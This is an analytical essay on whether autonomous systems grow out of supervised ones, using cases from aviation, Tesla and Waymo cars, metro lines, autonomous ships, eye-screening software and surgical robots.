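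A single success also can't establish how often the system fails. To show that it fails no more than once in 1,000 landings, Garmin would need about 3,000 landings without a failure. Many of these can be test landings, since a healthy pilot who keeps her hands off the controls makes little difference to the landing. This is one case where evidence from supervised use applies quite well to unsupervised use, as long as the tests include the weather and damaged equipment that might be present in a real emergency.

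People can reasonably accept an emergency system that isn't reliable enough for routine flights. A system that lands safely 99 times in 100 would save nearly everyone whose only pilot had collapsed, but it would crash once in 100 flights if an airline used it for every landing. A company that sells an excellent emergency landing system may therefore still be far from building a pilotless aircraft, even though its system already does most of what such an aircraft would have to do.

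Fighter aircraft have a system with even narrower authority. The US Air Force began fitting automatic ground-collision avoidance to its F-16s in 2014, and the system has saved more than ten pilots. A computer compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive before he regained consciousness.

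Here the system monitors while the pilot flies, so the pilot can't become complacent from having nothing to do. The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent a crash. The system waits until almost the last moment to act, because a pilot flying low on purpose would soon switch it off if it kept interfering.

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX was designed to take control in one narrow situation, but false readings from a single sensor triggered it on two flights. Both crashed, killing 346 people. Limiting a machine's authority to one emergency makes the engineering easier, but the machine must still detect that emergency correctly.

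## The record on the road

Cars provide a fairer test than aircraft of whether autonomous systems descend from supervised ones, because companies have tried both routes with similar vehicles on similar roads. Google built a supervised system, gave it up and went on to make robotaxis. Tesla kept selling its supervised system and now runs robotaxis too.

### Google's AutoPilot

Google's founders started a self-driving project in 2009 by asking a small team to get a car to drive ten difficult 160-kilometre routes around San Francisco, each without human intervention. The team succeeded within about a year. In a speech that Waymo (2019) published, John Krafcik recalled that the first product idea was a car that would drive itself on motorways while its driver supervised. Google called it "AutoPilot" internally. Gulf Times' *Google ditches autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind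 wheel* adds that the company saw it as a quick way to get on the market.

In late 2012 or early 2013 (Waymo's accounts differ), Google lent the system to employees with long commutes, including the man Urmson described looking for his laptop at 65 miles per hour. They drove a Lexus onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had promised to watch the road at all times, and they knew that cameras were recording them and that Google would take the car back if they broke the rules. The videos showed people texting and putting on make-up, and Google ended the project after a few weeks, when a driver fell asleep at 90 kilometres an hour.

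According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers all found the commute less tiring, and one woman now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. Google stopped because of what the drivers did, not because the car drove badly. It considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but research on how drivers retake control was discouraging. In one study drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in another some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. Google also wanted to help people who can't drive, and a car that needs a supervising driver is no use to them.

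The trial is good evidence that a promise and a camera aren't enough to keep people watching the road, but weaker evidence that no supervised system can be safe. A few videos don't show how many employees behaved like this, or how often. Later systems also warn drivers who look away, and such warnings helped somewhat in the Gothenburg experiments.

Krafcik called the next vehicle, a low-speed car named Firefly, a "clean-sheet approach", but only the vehicle was new. It used the third generation of the project's own technology. Google later retired Firefly and fitted the fourth generation to Chrysler minivans, and the fifth went into Jaguars. The robotaxis were therefore adapted production cars that used much of the work from the years of supervised development.

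Removing the driver still took years. Google gave one fully driverless ride on public roads in 2015 and began small-scale driverless testing in 2017. That was four years after it abandoned a motorway system that worked well enough for someone to fall asleep in the car. Some of the delay came from moving to city streets, which are harder to drive on than motorways, rather than from removing the driver.

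AutoPilot never reached customers, so it doesn't count as a fielded supervised product. On the descent test, Waymo's history is only weak evidence for separate designs, because Google abandoned the supervised approach before learning what it would produce.

### From Tesla's customers to its robotaxis

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is clearly a fielded product. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, and more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with one. Musk still expects it to become unsupervised. On an earnings call transcribed in EVwire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* (2026), he described a series of major improvements that Tesla believes will lead to unsupervised driving wherever it is legal.

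The robotaxi service has grown in the following steps.

| Date | What Tesla did | Human on board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Started rides in Austin with 10 to 12 Model Y cars | A monitor |
| January 2026 | Began removing the monitors in Austin | None in some cars |
| April 2026 | Started unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston | None |
| July 2026 | Started unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa | None |
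| September 2026 | Added the Cybercab in Austin | None |
| November 2026 | Opened in Fort Worth, the seventh city | None |

Tesla (2026) announced the April launches in a letter to shareholders, and its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) covers the July launches. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) reports the opening in Fort Worth. Tesla removed the monitors in Austin gradually. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) notes that the whole fleet there did not seem to be running without them until August. That was seven months after Musk had announced their removal, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). By December, Kothari writes, Tesla's fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, though some were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla still used safety drivers in July.

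Tesla therefore turned a supervised product into a driverless service, though Krafcik had called that idea a misconception. But it did so by modifying the software, limiting the service to particular areas and employing remote operators who sometimes drive the cars, rather than by sending an update to its customers. Before opening in a new city, it tests there, gets permits and trains the local emergency services. In effect, Tesla took a system that worked almost everywhere under supervision and removed the human in a few chosen places, so at that point its method looked a lot like Waymo's.

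Tesla's robotaxi service has also expanded more slowly than Musk expected. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026) cites his July 2025 forecast that the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of that year. The metropolitan areas around the seven cities hold less than a tenth of the population, and the service covers only parts of them.

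The law explains some of this pattern. Kothari notes that most of the robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. In California, Tesla's permit for its Bay Area service covers supervised driving, so a human sits at the wheel there, while similar cars in Austin have no one at the wheel. This difference doesn't show whether the cars would be safe without a driver in San Francisco, because Tesla hasn't had to prove it. Federal rules may matter too. 苏 reports that the US road safety regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets safety standards.

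### What Tesla's customers still lack

No customer's car drives unsupervised yet. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, expects customers to get the robotaxis' software with version 15 of FSD, around the second quarter of 2027. The supervised and robotaxi versions have therefore diverged, and Tesla plans to merge them.

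According to a shareholder's question that Lambert quotes, Tesla has admitted that cars with Hardware 3, an older version of its computer and cameras, can't support unsupervised driving. Tesla has given these cars "v14 lite", a version of FSD that imitates the full version's driving within the limits of the older equipment. But their owners paid for unsupervised driving, and at the October earnings call Tesla skipped the question of whether they would get free upgrades.

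This result is a problem for both sides. Musk's 2016 plan to sell the hardware first and refine the software later has failed for these cars. But if a more powerful computer and better cameras are enough, the cars need more capacity rather than a new function. On the requirements test, that looks more like a continuous path than the port truck's missing brake circuit did.

The robotaxis' record can't show whether Tesla's ordinary cars have all the backups they need. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026) describes Tesla as using the same hardware and AI in its ordinary cars and robotaxis. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December took about 500,000 hours. If a steering motor fails once in 10 million hours, the chance that at least one failed in that time is about 5 percent. So a fleet with no backup steering would probably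 have the same record so far as one with excellent backup steering.

### The retreat from Level 3

Carmakers in Europe are pulling back from Level 3, the level between supervised cars and robotaxis. If autonomy progressed continuously, more cars should be reaching that level. Mercedes and BMW were the first to sell Level 3 there. BMW's system let the driver look away on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour. 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that BMW plans to stop offering it in the 7 Series and improve its supervised systems instead. Mercedes is shifting its attention to a supervised system that works in many more places. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, but shelved it before any customer could buy it.

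Mercedes and BMW may return to Level 3. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes them as leaving it *vorerst*, or for the time being. Among the commercial reasons, the data company Mobility Global cites the small range of conditions in which Level 3 works, its high cost and how seldom people use it. The companies also have technical and legal reasons. The car needs backup equipment and testing against many rare situations, and the maker takes on some of the responsibility while the system is driving.

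These reasons are hard to separate, because engineering and legal risk both raise the price. As an invented example, suppose the extra equipment and testing cost $6,000 per car. A driver who spends 30 hours a year in the kind of traffic jam the system can handle would use it for 300 hours in ten years, at $20 an hour. In a robotaxi that works 12 hours a day for five years, the same $6,000 comes to about 27 cents an hour. Even equipment ten times as expensive would cost the robotaxi less than $3 an hour, far below a driver's wage. Level 3 therefore requires some of a robotaxi's equipment without saving anyone's wages.

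German law lets drivers use Level 3, and *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) explains that it already allows robotaxis in principle too, so a ban wasn't the problem. Abendzeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026) reports that robotaxis from Waymo and the Chinese company Momenta are coming to Munich, BMW's home city. BMW says it is staying out of the robotaxi business to concentrate on private cars, but Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a German expert on the car industry, suspects less flattering reasons.

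Stellantis is the clearest example of a company skipping an intermediate level of autonomy. It shelved Level 3, but in June 2026 it signed a nonbinding memorandum with Wayve and Uber to explore Level 4 robotaxis worldwide (Vimal, 2026, *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services*). The memorandum is better evidence of Stellantis's interest in Level 4 than of what it will build.

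On the gaps test, the retreat supports separate designs, but it doesn't show that Level 3 is unsafe or impossible to build. Customers could buy it, though few thought it worth the money. Many more might have if it had worked at 130 kilometres an hour on every motorway.

### Level 3 in China

In China, by contrast, the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, from Changan and Arcfox, for limited speeds on certain roads. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen has also begun testing Level 3 on public roads in Hefei and wants the technology to be ready in China by 2027.

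Volkswagen's plan in China follows the levels in order. Its Chinese software unit, CARIZON, already has a supervised system meant for all kinds of road and also supplies the software for Level 3. Volkswagen is designing a chip that it says can support anything up to Level 4. To find rare situations, it runs simulations equivalent to 5 million kilometres of safety testing a day, and hopes to double that.

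So far Volkswagen's permit lets it test Level 3 cars but not sell them, and the company hasn't disclosed how many test cars it has or which roads they may use. BMW and Mercedes got further before they stepped back. The Chinese plans are evidence that large companies still expect people to want Level 3, but not yet evidence that anyone will keep using it.

The difference between China and Europe also makes a purely technical explanation of the retreat less likely, since carmakers in both places can buy similar sensors and chips. European carmakers had permission for years and found few buyers. If Chinese carmakers find equally few, the commercial explanation will look much stronger. Permits granted level by level may encourage companies to go through the levels in order.

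### Hyundai's robotaxi comes first

On December 2, 2026, Motional, Hyundai's self-driving joint venture, began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel. People order the cars, adapted Hyundai Ioniq 5s, through Uber at the normal fare. Motional had been running trials with Uber since 2022 and had driven more than a million miles in the city.

According to The Korea Daily, Hyundai won't offer customers an advanced supervised system that lets them take their hands off the wheel until the second half of 2028. That version will use technology from the chipmaker Nvidia, and a version with Hyundai's own AI will follow a year later. If all goes to plan, Hyundai will have had a Level 4 service for almost two years before it sells a "Level 2++" car.

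Hyundai's order of launch is hard to reconcile with the idea that each level builds on the one below, because it shows that a carmaker can have a robotaxi without first selling an advanced supervised car. But Hyundai already sells simpler driver assistance, so it hasn't skipped Level 2 altogether. Motional is also a separate company with its own engineers, so the order doesn't show that one team worked through the levels backwards.

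Cost is probably the main reason for the order. Motional's robotaxi has more than 30 sensors, including lidar units that The Korea Daily prices in the millions of won, or at least several hundred dollars. A robotaxi company can recover that money by not paying drivers, but a family buying a car can't.

The two systems also have different jobs. Motional's cars drive in one city, using detailed maps and some driving rules that engineers wrote in advance. A private car has to cope with any road its owner chooses, which is why some experts told The Korea Daily that Level 4 can be easier in some respects. The airport shuttles were a much earlier example. Hyundai's sequence would therefore not surprise critics of a single scale, because the robotaxi relies less on a human, while the private car will handle a wider range of roads.

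### One software base, two products

The best current case for a continuous path is that several companies, including Tesla, Mobileye, Wayve and Momenta, want to use the same software for supervised cars and robotaxis. Hyundai hopes to do the same by extending its own AI from Level 2++ to Level 4.

Jeon Byung-wook, who runs a self-driving research centre at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, thinks this can't work for systems like Hyundai's. He told The Korea Daily that the AI models for robotaxis and supervised cars are "fundamentally not shareable". Engineers build a robotaxi's model around its particular set of cameras, radar and lidar, while a supervised car typically relies mainly on cameras.

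He is probably right that a company can't copy a finished model from one car to the other, but it may be able to transfer much of what went into the model. With v14 lite, for example, Tesla carried the behaviour of its newer system over to cars with different cameras and a weaker computer, though that is a smaller change than adding lidar. A company can also reuse its recordings of rare events, its simulators and its engineers' experience, even if it has to train a new model for each set of sensors.

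Each company shares something different. Mobileye shares chips and much of its software across its range, and treats the extra radar and lidar as an addition to an existing product. Wayve trains an AI model that it wants carmakers to use in cars at several levels. Its cars in London still have licensed drivers, so it hasn't yet had to show there what else a driverless car would need. Momenta sells driver assistance to carmakers and uses data from their customers' cars to develop its robotaxis. Its business is the closest of the three to Tesla's, but its systems go into cars that other companies make, so it has less control than Tesla over the brakes and steering.

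That last problem affects every company that supplies only the driving software, because the carmaker still has to fit the backups however good the software is.

### Waymo in private cars

Waymo might reach private cars from the opposite direction. In October 2026, Toyota (2026) announced that it would build a robotaxi version of its electric bZ4X for Waymo at a factory in Japan. Workers there will both assemble the base vehicle and fit Waymo's equipment. The companies will start testing the cars in Japan in 2027 and plan to take them to Britain and other markets later.

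Toyota and Waymo also made a modest commitment to "continue to explore" self-driving technology for cars that people own. Krafcik said in 2019 that carmakers wanted to offer Waymo's technology to their customers and that Waymo would find a way to do it, but seven years later nobody can buy a car with it.

If they succeed, they could keep most of the driving software, but the rest would need more work. Depot staff can clean a robotaxi's sensors and repair it, whereas a private owner might ignore a cracked lidar cover for months. The owner would also want to leave the cities that Waymo has mapped, and the car would then have to refuse or let the owner drive. If the car had a steering wheel and a supervised mode for other roads, it would operate at two levels on a single trip.

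Such a car would show that the technology for private cars and robotaxis can converge, but not that supervised systems develop into unsupervised ones, because Waymo would have removed the human driver first and brought one back later.

### Counting the cases

Most companies with driverless services set out to build them from the beginning. Waymo (after 2013), Motional, Zoox and Baidu all did so, and all tested their cars with safety drivers first. Tesla is the only one whose robotaxis developed from a supervised product with many customers.

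That doesn't make the driverless-first route four times as good, because many companies tried it and failed. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Hardly anyone but Tesla has tried to turn a mass-market supervised system into a robotaxi, so we don't know how often that would work. One success in one attempt could come from a route that works nearly every time or from one that works one time in 20.

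The cases aren't independent either. Engineers move between companies and take their opinions with them, and Google's story about its sleeping driver has been public for years. If four companies avoided supervised products because they had all heard the same story, they provide little more evidence than one company would. They also faced many of the same regulators and investors.

A single case can refute a claim that something is impossible. Tesla's robotaxis show that a supervised product can lead to a driverless service, at least in limited areas and with some remote driving. Waymo and Motional show that a company can develop a driverless service without first selling an advanced supervised system. These cases don't establish which route is cheaper or more likely to work for a carmaker.

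The planned release of FSD version 15 would be a much stronger test of the continuous path. The cars would belong to customers who had bought them as supervised products, and Tesla would have less control over where they were driven and how well they were maintained. If Tesla removed the need for supervision with software alone, and took responsibility for keeping the cars safe, this would be the first clear case of customers' supervised cars becoming unsupervised. If the software came with new computers or worked only inside the robotaxi areas, the result would be as mixed as the record so far.

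## The record in rail, shipping and medicine

For decades, drivers supervised the automatic trains on Line 1 of the Paris metro. Since the end of 2012, the trains have run without drivers. Tesla hopes to make roughly the same change with its customers' cars. Trains, ships and medical devices are useful comparisons with cars because they differ widely in how much engineers can control their surroundings. The descent and gaps tests apply to all three.

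### Five grades on the railway

Railway engineers sort metro lines into grades of automation, numbered 0 to 4.

| Grade | Who drives | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight, as on a tram | Driver |
| 1 | A driver, with a system that brakes if she goes too fast or passes a red signal | Driver |
| 2 | The system, from one station to the next | A driver who starts the train, watches the track and takes over if necessary |
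| 3 | The system | An attendant who looks after the doors and passengers, and can drive in an emergency |
| 4 | The system | None |

Grade 2, supervised automation, has been a very stable product. The Paris operator RATP (2016) reported that 90 percent of its metro network was at this grade and traced its work on automation back to the 1950s. Grade 4 trains run unsupervised. Control-room staff follow them and deal with breakdowns, but the signalling keeps the trains apart whether or not anyone is watching.

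According to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), 14 percent of the world's 831 metro lines ran at grade 4 at the end of 2023, up from 9 percent ten years earlier. That is about 115 lines in 60 cities. UITP's count includes some monorails and people movers. Its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 64 such lines in 2018, totalling 1,026 kilometres. UITP expected the length to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects stayed on schedule, but it only slightly more than doubled, to 2,279 kilometres.

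These figures don't separate grade 3 from the lower grades, but grade 3 seems to be rare. The best-known example is London's Docklands Light Railway, which has carried an attendant on each train since it opened in 1987. It has worked for almost 40 years, so a grade 3 railway can be run safely for decades.

Wages probably explain why few cities have copied it. If a round trip on a line takes 80 minutes, the operator needs 20 trains to run one every four minutes and 40 to run one every two minutes. At grade 2 each train needs a driver, and at grade 3 each needs an attendant, who costs about as much. At grade 4 the operator can double the service without adding onboard staff. European carmakers had a similar problem with Level 3. On the gaps test, rail mostly fits the view that the levels are separate designs, though the reason has little to do with engineering.

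### New lines and converted lines

The first grade 4 lines, which were small people movers, opened in Japan in 1981. Lille followed in 1983 with what is usually considered the first driverless metro. It had short trains and platform walls with doors that opened only when a train was there. In 1998 Paris opened Line 14, which RATP calls the first fully automated high-capacity metro. These lines were designed from the start to run without drivers. Most of the recent growth has also come from new lines, many of them in China.

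Converting an old line is harder because the driver's jobs must be done another way, including noticing people on the track, judging whether the doors are clear and getting a stopped train moving again. To convert Line 1, which dates from 1900, RATP added platform doors, bought new trains and installed new signalling. RATP describes such signalling as a system in which each train radios its position to a trackside computer, which radios back how far the train may go. The first driverless trains ran in November 2011, alongside trains that still had drivers, and the last drivers left about a year later. RATP then converted Line 4 in much the same way, finishing around the end of 2023.

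When Nuremberg converted its U2 line to driverless operation in 2010, it used sensors that detect a person on the track at a station and stop the trains, instead of installing platform doors. Engineers had to either keep people off the track or detect them once they were on it. On the requirements test, this counts against a purely continuous path, because making a grade 2 train drive more smoothly would not have enabled it to detect someone who had fallen in front of it.

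UITP notes that a growing number of cities have followed Paris and Nuremberg, and Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* gives Madrid's Line 6 as an example. On the descent test, these conversions are the clearest support for the continuous path in any sector. Paris's Line 1 was a supervised product that its operator could have kept running with drivers indefinitely, and it became unsupervised while passengers kept using it.

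To make Line 1 driverless, RATP replaced its supervised trains rather than improving them. It moved the old trains to Line 4, where they continued to run with drivers, and kept Line 1's tunnel, track and stations. Both cities already had a driverless line before they converted an old one. Nuremberg had opened the U3 in 2008, and Paris had run Line 14 for 13 years. The best evidence that Line 1 would be safe without drivers therefore probably came from Line 14, not from Line 1's own record with drivers.

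Rail engineers had an advantage over carmakers because some of the equipment that driverless trains need is useful even while trains still have drivers. Platform doors protect passengers as soon as they are in place, and a city can install them one station at a time. A spare steering motor, by contrast, does little for a driver who is already steering. So even where an unsupervised rail system needs something new, the operator may be able to pay for it in stages that are each useful.

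### How shipping lost its four degrees

In 2018, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, began checking which of its rules would hinder autonomous ships. It defined four degrees of autonomy to organise the work (IMO, 2018).

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seafarers, with some automated processes and decision support | Yes |
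| 2 | People at another location | Yes |
| 3 | People at another location | No |
| 4 | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

IMO described its list of degrees of autonomy as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship might operate at several degrees in one voyage. The list combines who makes the decisions with where the people are, which makes some ships hard to place. A ship that navigates by itself but carries three engineers to look after its machinery seems to belong at the fourth degree because of the navigation and at the first because of the engineers. A ship at the third degree might have hardly any automation, since a person ashore could be steering it by hand.

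In 2021 IMO still expected its future code for these ships to suit "all four degrees of autonomy". It adopted the code in May 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), replaces the degrees with "modes of operation". The ship's documents must specify for each function whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs it, who supervises it, and where they are. The mode can change from one phase of a voyage to the next. For example, someone ashore might steer the ship out of harbour, software might navigate at sea, and a crew might handle the mooring ropes on arrival.

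This is very close to what critics of a single scale had asked for. IMO's code also defines an autonomous process in nearly the all-or-nothing way that Rødseth and Wennersberg had proposed. The two ideas are compatible because each function, rather than the ship as a whole, is classed as autonomous or not. The definition of an autonomous ship still partly reflects the old scale, since it says such a ship can operate independently of people "to a varying degree".

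The code requires every ship to have a human master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board. The people managing the ship must always be "able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions. A ship that follows the code therefore never operates unsupervised, however good its software is. But it still needs much of what an unsupervised ship would need. If it leaves the conditions it can handle, it must enter a fallback state that its designers chose in advance, without endangering people or other ships. If it loses its connection to the shore after a security breach, it must be able to stay in that state until the connection is safe again.

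One reason to require both is that the people ashore may look after several ships. In an example from IMO, a control centre's operators have approval to control one ship, and if the company adds a second, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. The operators' workload affects whether the first ship is safe even though the ship itself hasn't changed, and a level assigned only to the ship could not capture that.

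The code is voluntary for now. IMO plans to collect experience with it for several years and bring a mandatory version into force in January 2032. It has little experience to draw on so far. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports IMO's observation that few ships operate without a crew or by remote control, though companies are testing more of them.

The *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship that serves a Norwegian fertiliser factory, shows how slow a continuous progression to autonomy can be. In 2017 its owner planned to sail it with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously from 2020. It entered regular service in 2022 with a crew on board and still had one in 2024, even though, as Rødseth and Wennersberg point out, it stays in fairly sheltered national waters. The delay suggests that removing a few crew members from one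 small ship saves too little to justify hurrying, but it doesn't prove that the continuous path is wrong.

In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) adapted the car levels to the different jobs on a warship. They consider Level 3 close to unusable for long drives but accept Level 4 for cars, since a car can detect when it is nearing the end of its approved area and hand over control in an orderly way. On a warship they would also avoid Level 4 if possible, because battle damage could force a handover at any moment to a sailor who was doing something else and is out of practice.

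Frizell and Weir also describe how a navy could create a Level 3 job by accident. Suppose two sailors each do a task with some help from a computer. The navy automates both tasks and keeps one sailor to watch them. It now has two highly automated systems and a smaller crew, but it has also turned an operator into a monitor. Frizell and Weir warn that this change is easy to miss in a more complicated team, especially if the designers have defined the task too narrowly.

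### Software that reads the eye alone

Medical software can advise a clinician or make a decision without her. Since 1998 American radiologists have been able to use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist still reads the whole image herself and decides what to do. This is safer than having a driver supervise an automated car, because the radiologist is doing the task rather than monitoring it. If she ignores the software, the patient is no worse off than before it existed.

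In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician reading the image. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office, with about four hours of training, takes four photographs. One program checks whether the photographs are good enough. Others look for specific signs of damage, such as tiny bleeds, and a final program combines their findings into a result. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist.

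*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the approval, which enrolled 900 patients at ten sites. Expert photographers also took more detailed images of the same patients, and an independent centre graded those images. The table gives the results for the 819 patients who had both a result from the system and a grade from the centre.

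| | More than mild disease | Mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software would refer | 173 | 65 |
| Software would not refer | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, IDx-DR detected 87.2 percent of the patients with disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others. If it was wrong about all 40 patients who lacked a complete expert grading, the detection rate falls to 80.7 percent. Most of the cases it missed were less urgent. Judged by the photographs, it caught 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye specialists examining patients directly found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software, but an outside centre supplied the diagnoses used to judge its accuracy.

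This trial avoids the main weakness of supervised driving data. Nobody corrected the software, so all its errors were visible, and they put no patients in danger because experts had graded the patients separately. A carmaker can't run the same test on the road, because an uncorrected error could mean hitting a pedestrian. Medical researchers can measure unsupervised performance before anyone relies on it, which is probably a large part of why diagnosis could skip a supervised stage.

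Testing under the wrong conditions can still give misleading results. An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 percent of cases in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the later drop of about ten points to a stricter comparison, less selective recruitment and photographs taken by less experienced staff. On the evidence test, this supports the critics of a single scale.

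IDx-DR also does much less than an eye specialist. The FDA approved it for adults aged 22 and over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial was not designed to test for other diseases, and the software did not flag six of the 11 patients with a sign that sometimes indicates glaucoma. If it can't get good enough photographs, as happened with 4 percent of patients, it gives no result. As a fallback, the doctor can then send the patient to a specialist.

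Responsibility shifted along with the task. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, though this is still exceptional. In 2020, the FDA cleared a second such system, EyeArt, from another company. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three trials of a third system with more than 1,200 patients.

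Removing the clinician has a drawback that supporters of the continuous path would recognise. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous software that reads eye images loses continual feedback. When a specialist checks every image, developers can use each disagreement to improve the next version, but when nobody checks, a missed case may be discovered only a year later or not at all. The benefit is that more people get an examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should, so for many of them the alternative to the software is no examination.

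### Surgical robots near the bottom of the scale

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 robots that the FDA had cleared, or cleared again with new abilities, between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement; four at Level 2, where the robot automates a particular task; and three at Level 3, where it can also plan the procedure for an individual patient. None were at Level 4 or 5.

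| Robot | Level | What it automates | First US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTAS | 3 | Choosing and extracting hair follicles for transplant | 2011 |
| Mona Lisa | 3 | Planning a prostate biopsy and positioning the needle guide | 2011 |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Some movements of instruments inside blood vessels | 2012 |
| TSolution One | 3 | Planning and cutting bone for a new hip or knee | 2015 |
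| Senhance | 2 | Moving the camera | 2017 |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removing prostate tissue with a water jet | 2017 |
| TMINI | 2 | Correcting for the surgeon's hand movements in knee surgery | 2023 |

The Level 2 robots are mostly newer than the Level 3 ones, the opposite of what we would expect if robots had progressed through the levels in order. The dates are only a rough guide, since a robot may have gained some of its automatic features after its first clearance. Still, a robot's level seems to depend more on the kind of tissue it operates on than on its age. Bone is rigid, so a robot can cut it according to a plan made from a scan the week before, whereas a bowel moves and changes shape as soon as a surgeon touches it.

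These machines also get different levels on different scales. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone cutting at level 4, one level above where Lee and colleagues put it. It puts lasers that reshape the eye to correct sight at the same level. In both procedures, a surgeon approves the plan and then watches the machine carry it out. Both are supervised automation, so "level 4" means something quite different in an operating theatre than in a robotaxi. Laboratory studies suggest that deciding on the plan, as the surgeon does, makes people better supervisors.

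Experiments have gone further than the products. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had performed a central part of gallbladder removal by itself. The robot, which had learned from recordings of people doing the procedure, clipped and cut the duct and artery in eight gallbladders from dead pigs. The task took 17 steps, and the robot succeeded every time, correcting some of its own mistakes. Eight successes don't establish a low failure rate, though, because a robot that failed 31 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The robot also didn't have to deal with bleeding or the movement of breathing, because the tissue was dead.

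The FDA's usual procedure suits a gradual approach. The makers of 44 of the 49 robots got clearance by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each acceptable by comparison with the last, produces a machine very unlike the first. Only 19 of the robots, including all three at Level 3, had data from clinical tests. Lee and colleagues also mention speculation that the FDA might require its strictest form of approval from Level 4 upwards. If so, a company that had reached Level 3 through small changes would face a much larger regulatory hurdle at Level 4.

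### Fenced tracks and open water

Of these sectors, rail most supports a continuous progression, because operators have converted supervised lines already in service, though they replaced the trains to do it. Eye screening supports separate designs, because IDx-DR reached American clinics as an autonomous product without first serving there as a specialist's assistant. Shipping supports critics of a single scale, since its regulator tried one and then classified each function separately.

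The surroundings explain much of the difference. Line 1 has 25 stations, so RATP could keep nearly everyone off the track by installing doors along about 50 platform edges. A robotaxi company can't put doors along every pavement in Paris, so it has to rely on software to avoid people in the road. The makers of IDx-DR controlled its surroundings more cheaply, by restricting which patients it sees and having it reject bad photographs.

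Autonomous operation requires a safe way to stop, even in simple surroundings. A ship in mid-ocean has little to collide with, but if its engine fails, nobody is nearby to repair it. A metro train can usually wait in the tunnel or roll on to the next station. In medicine, a patient whose photographs are too blurred for eye-screening software can see a specialist the following week, but a patient halfway through an operation can't wait. This may be the main reason why surgeons still supervise their robots while eye-screening software works alone.
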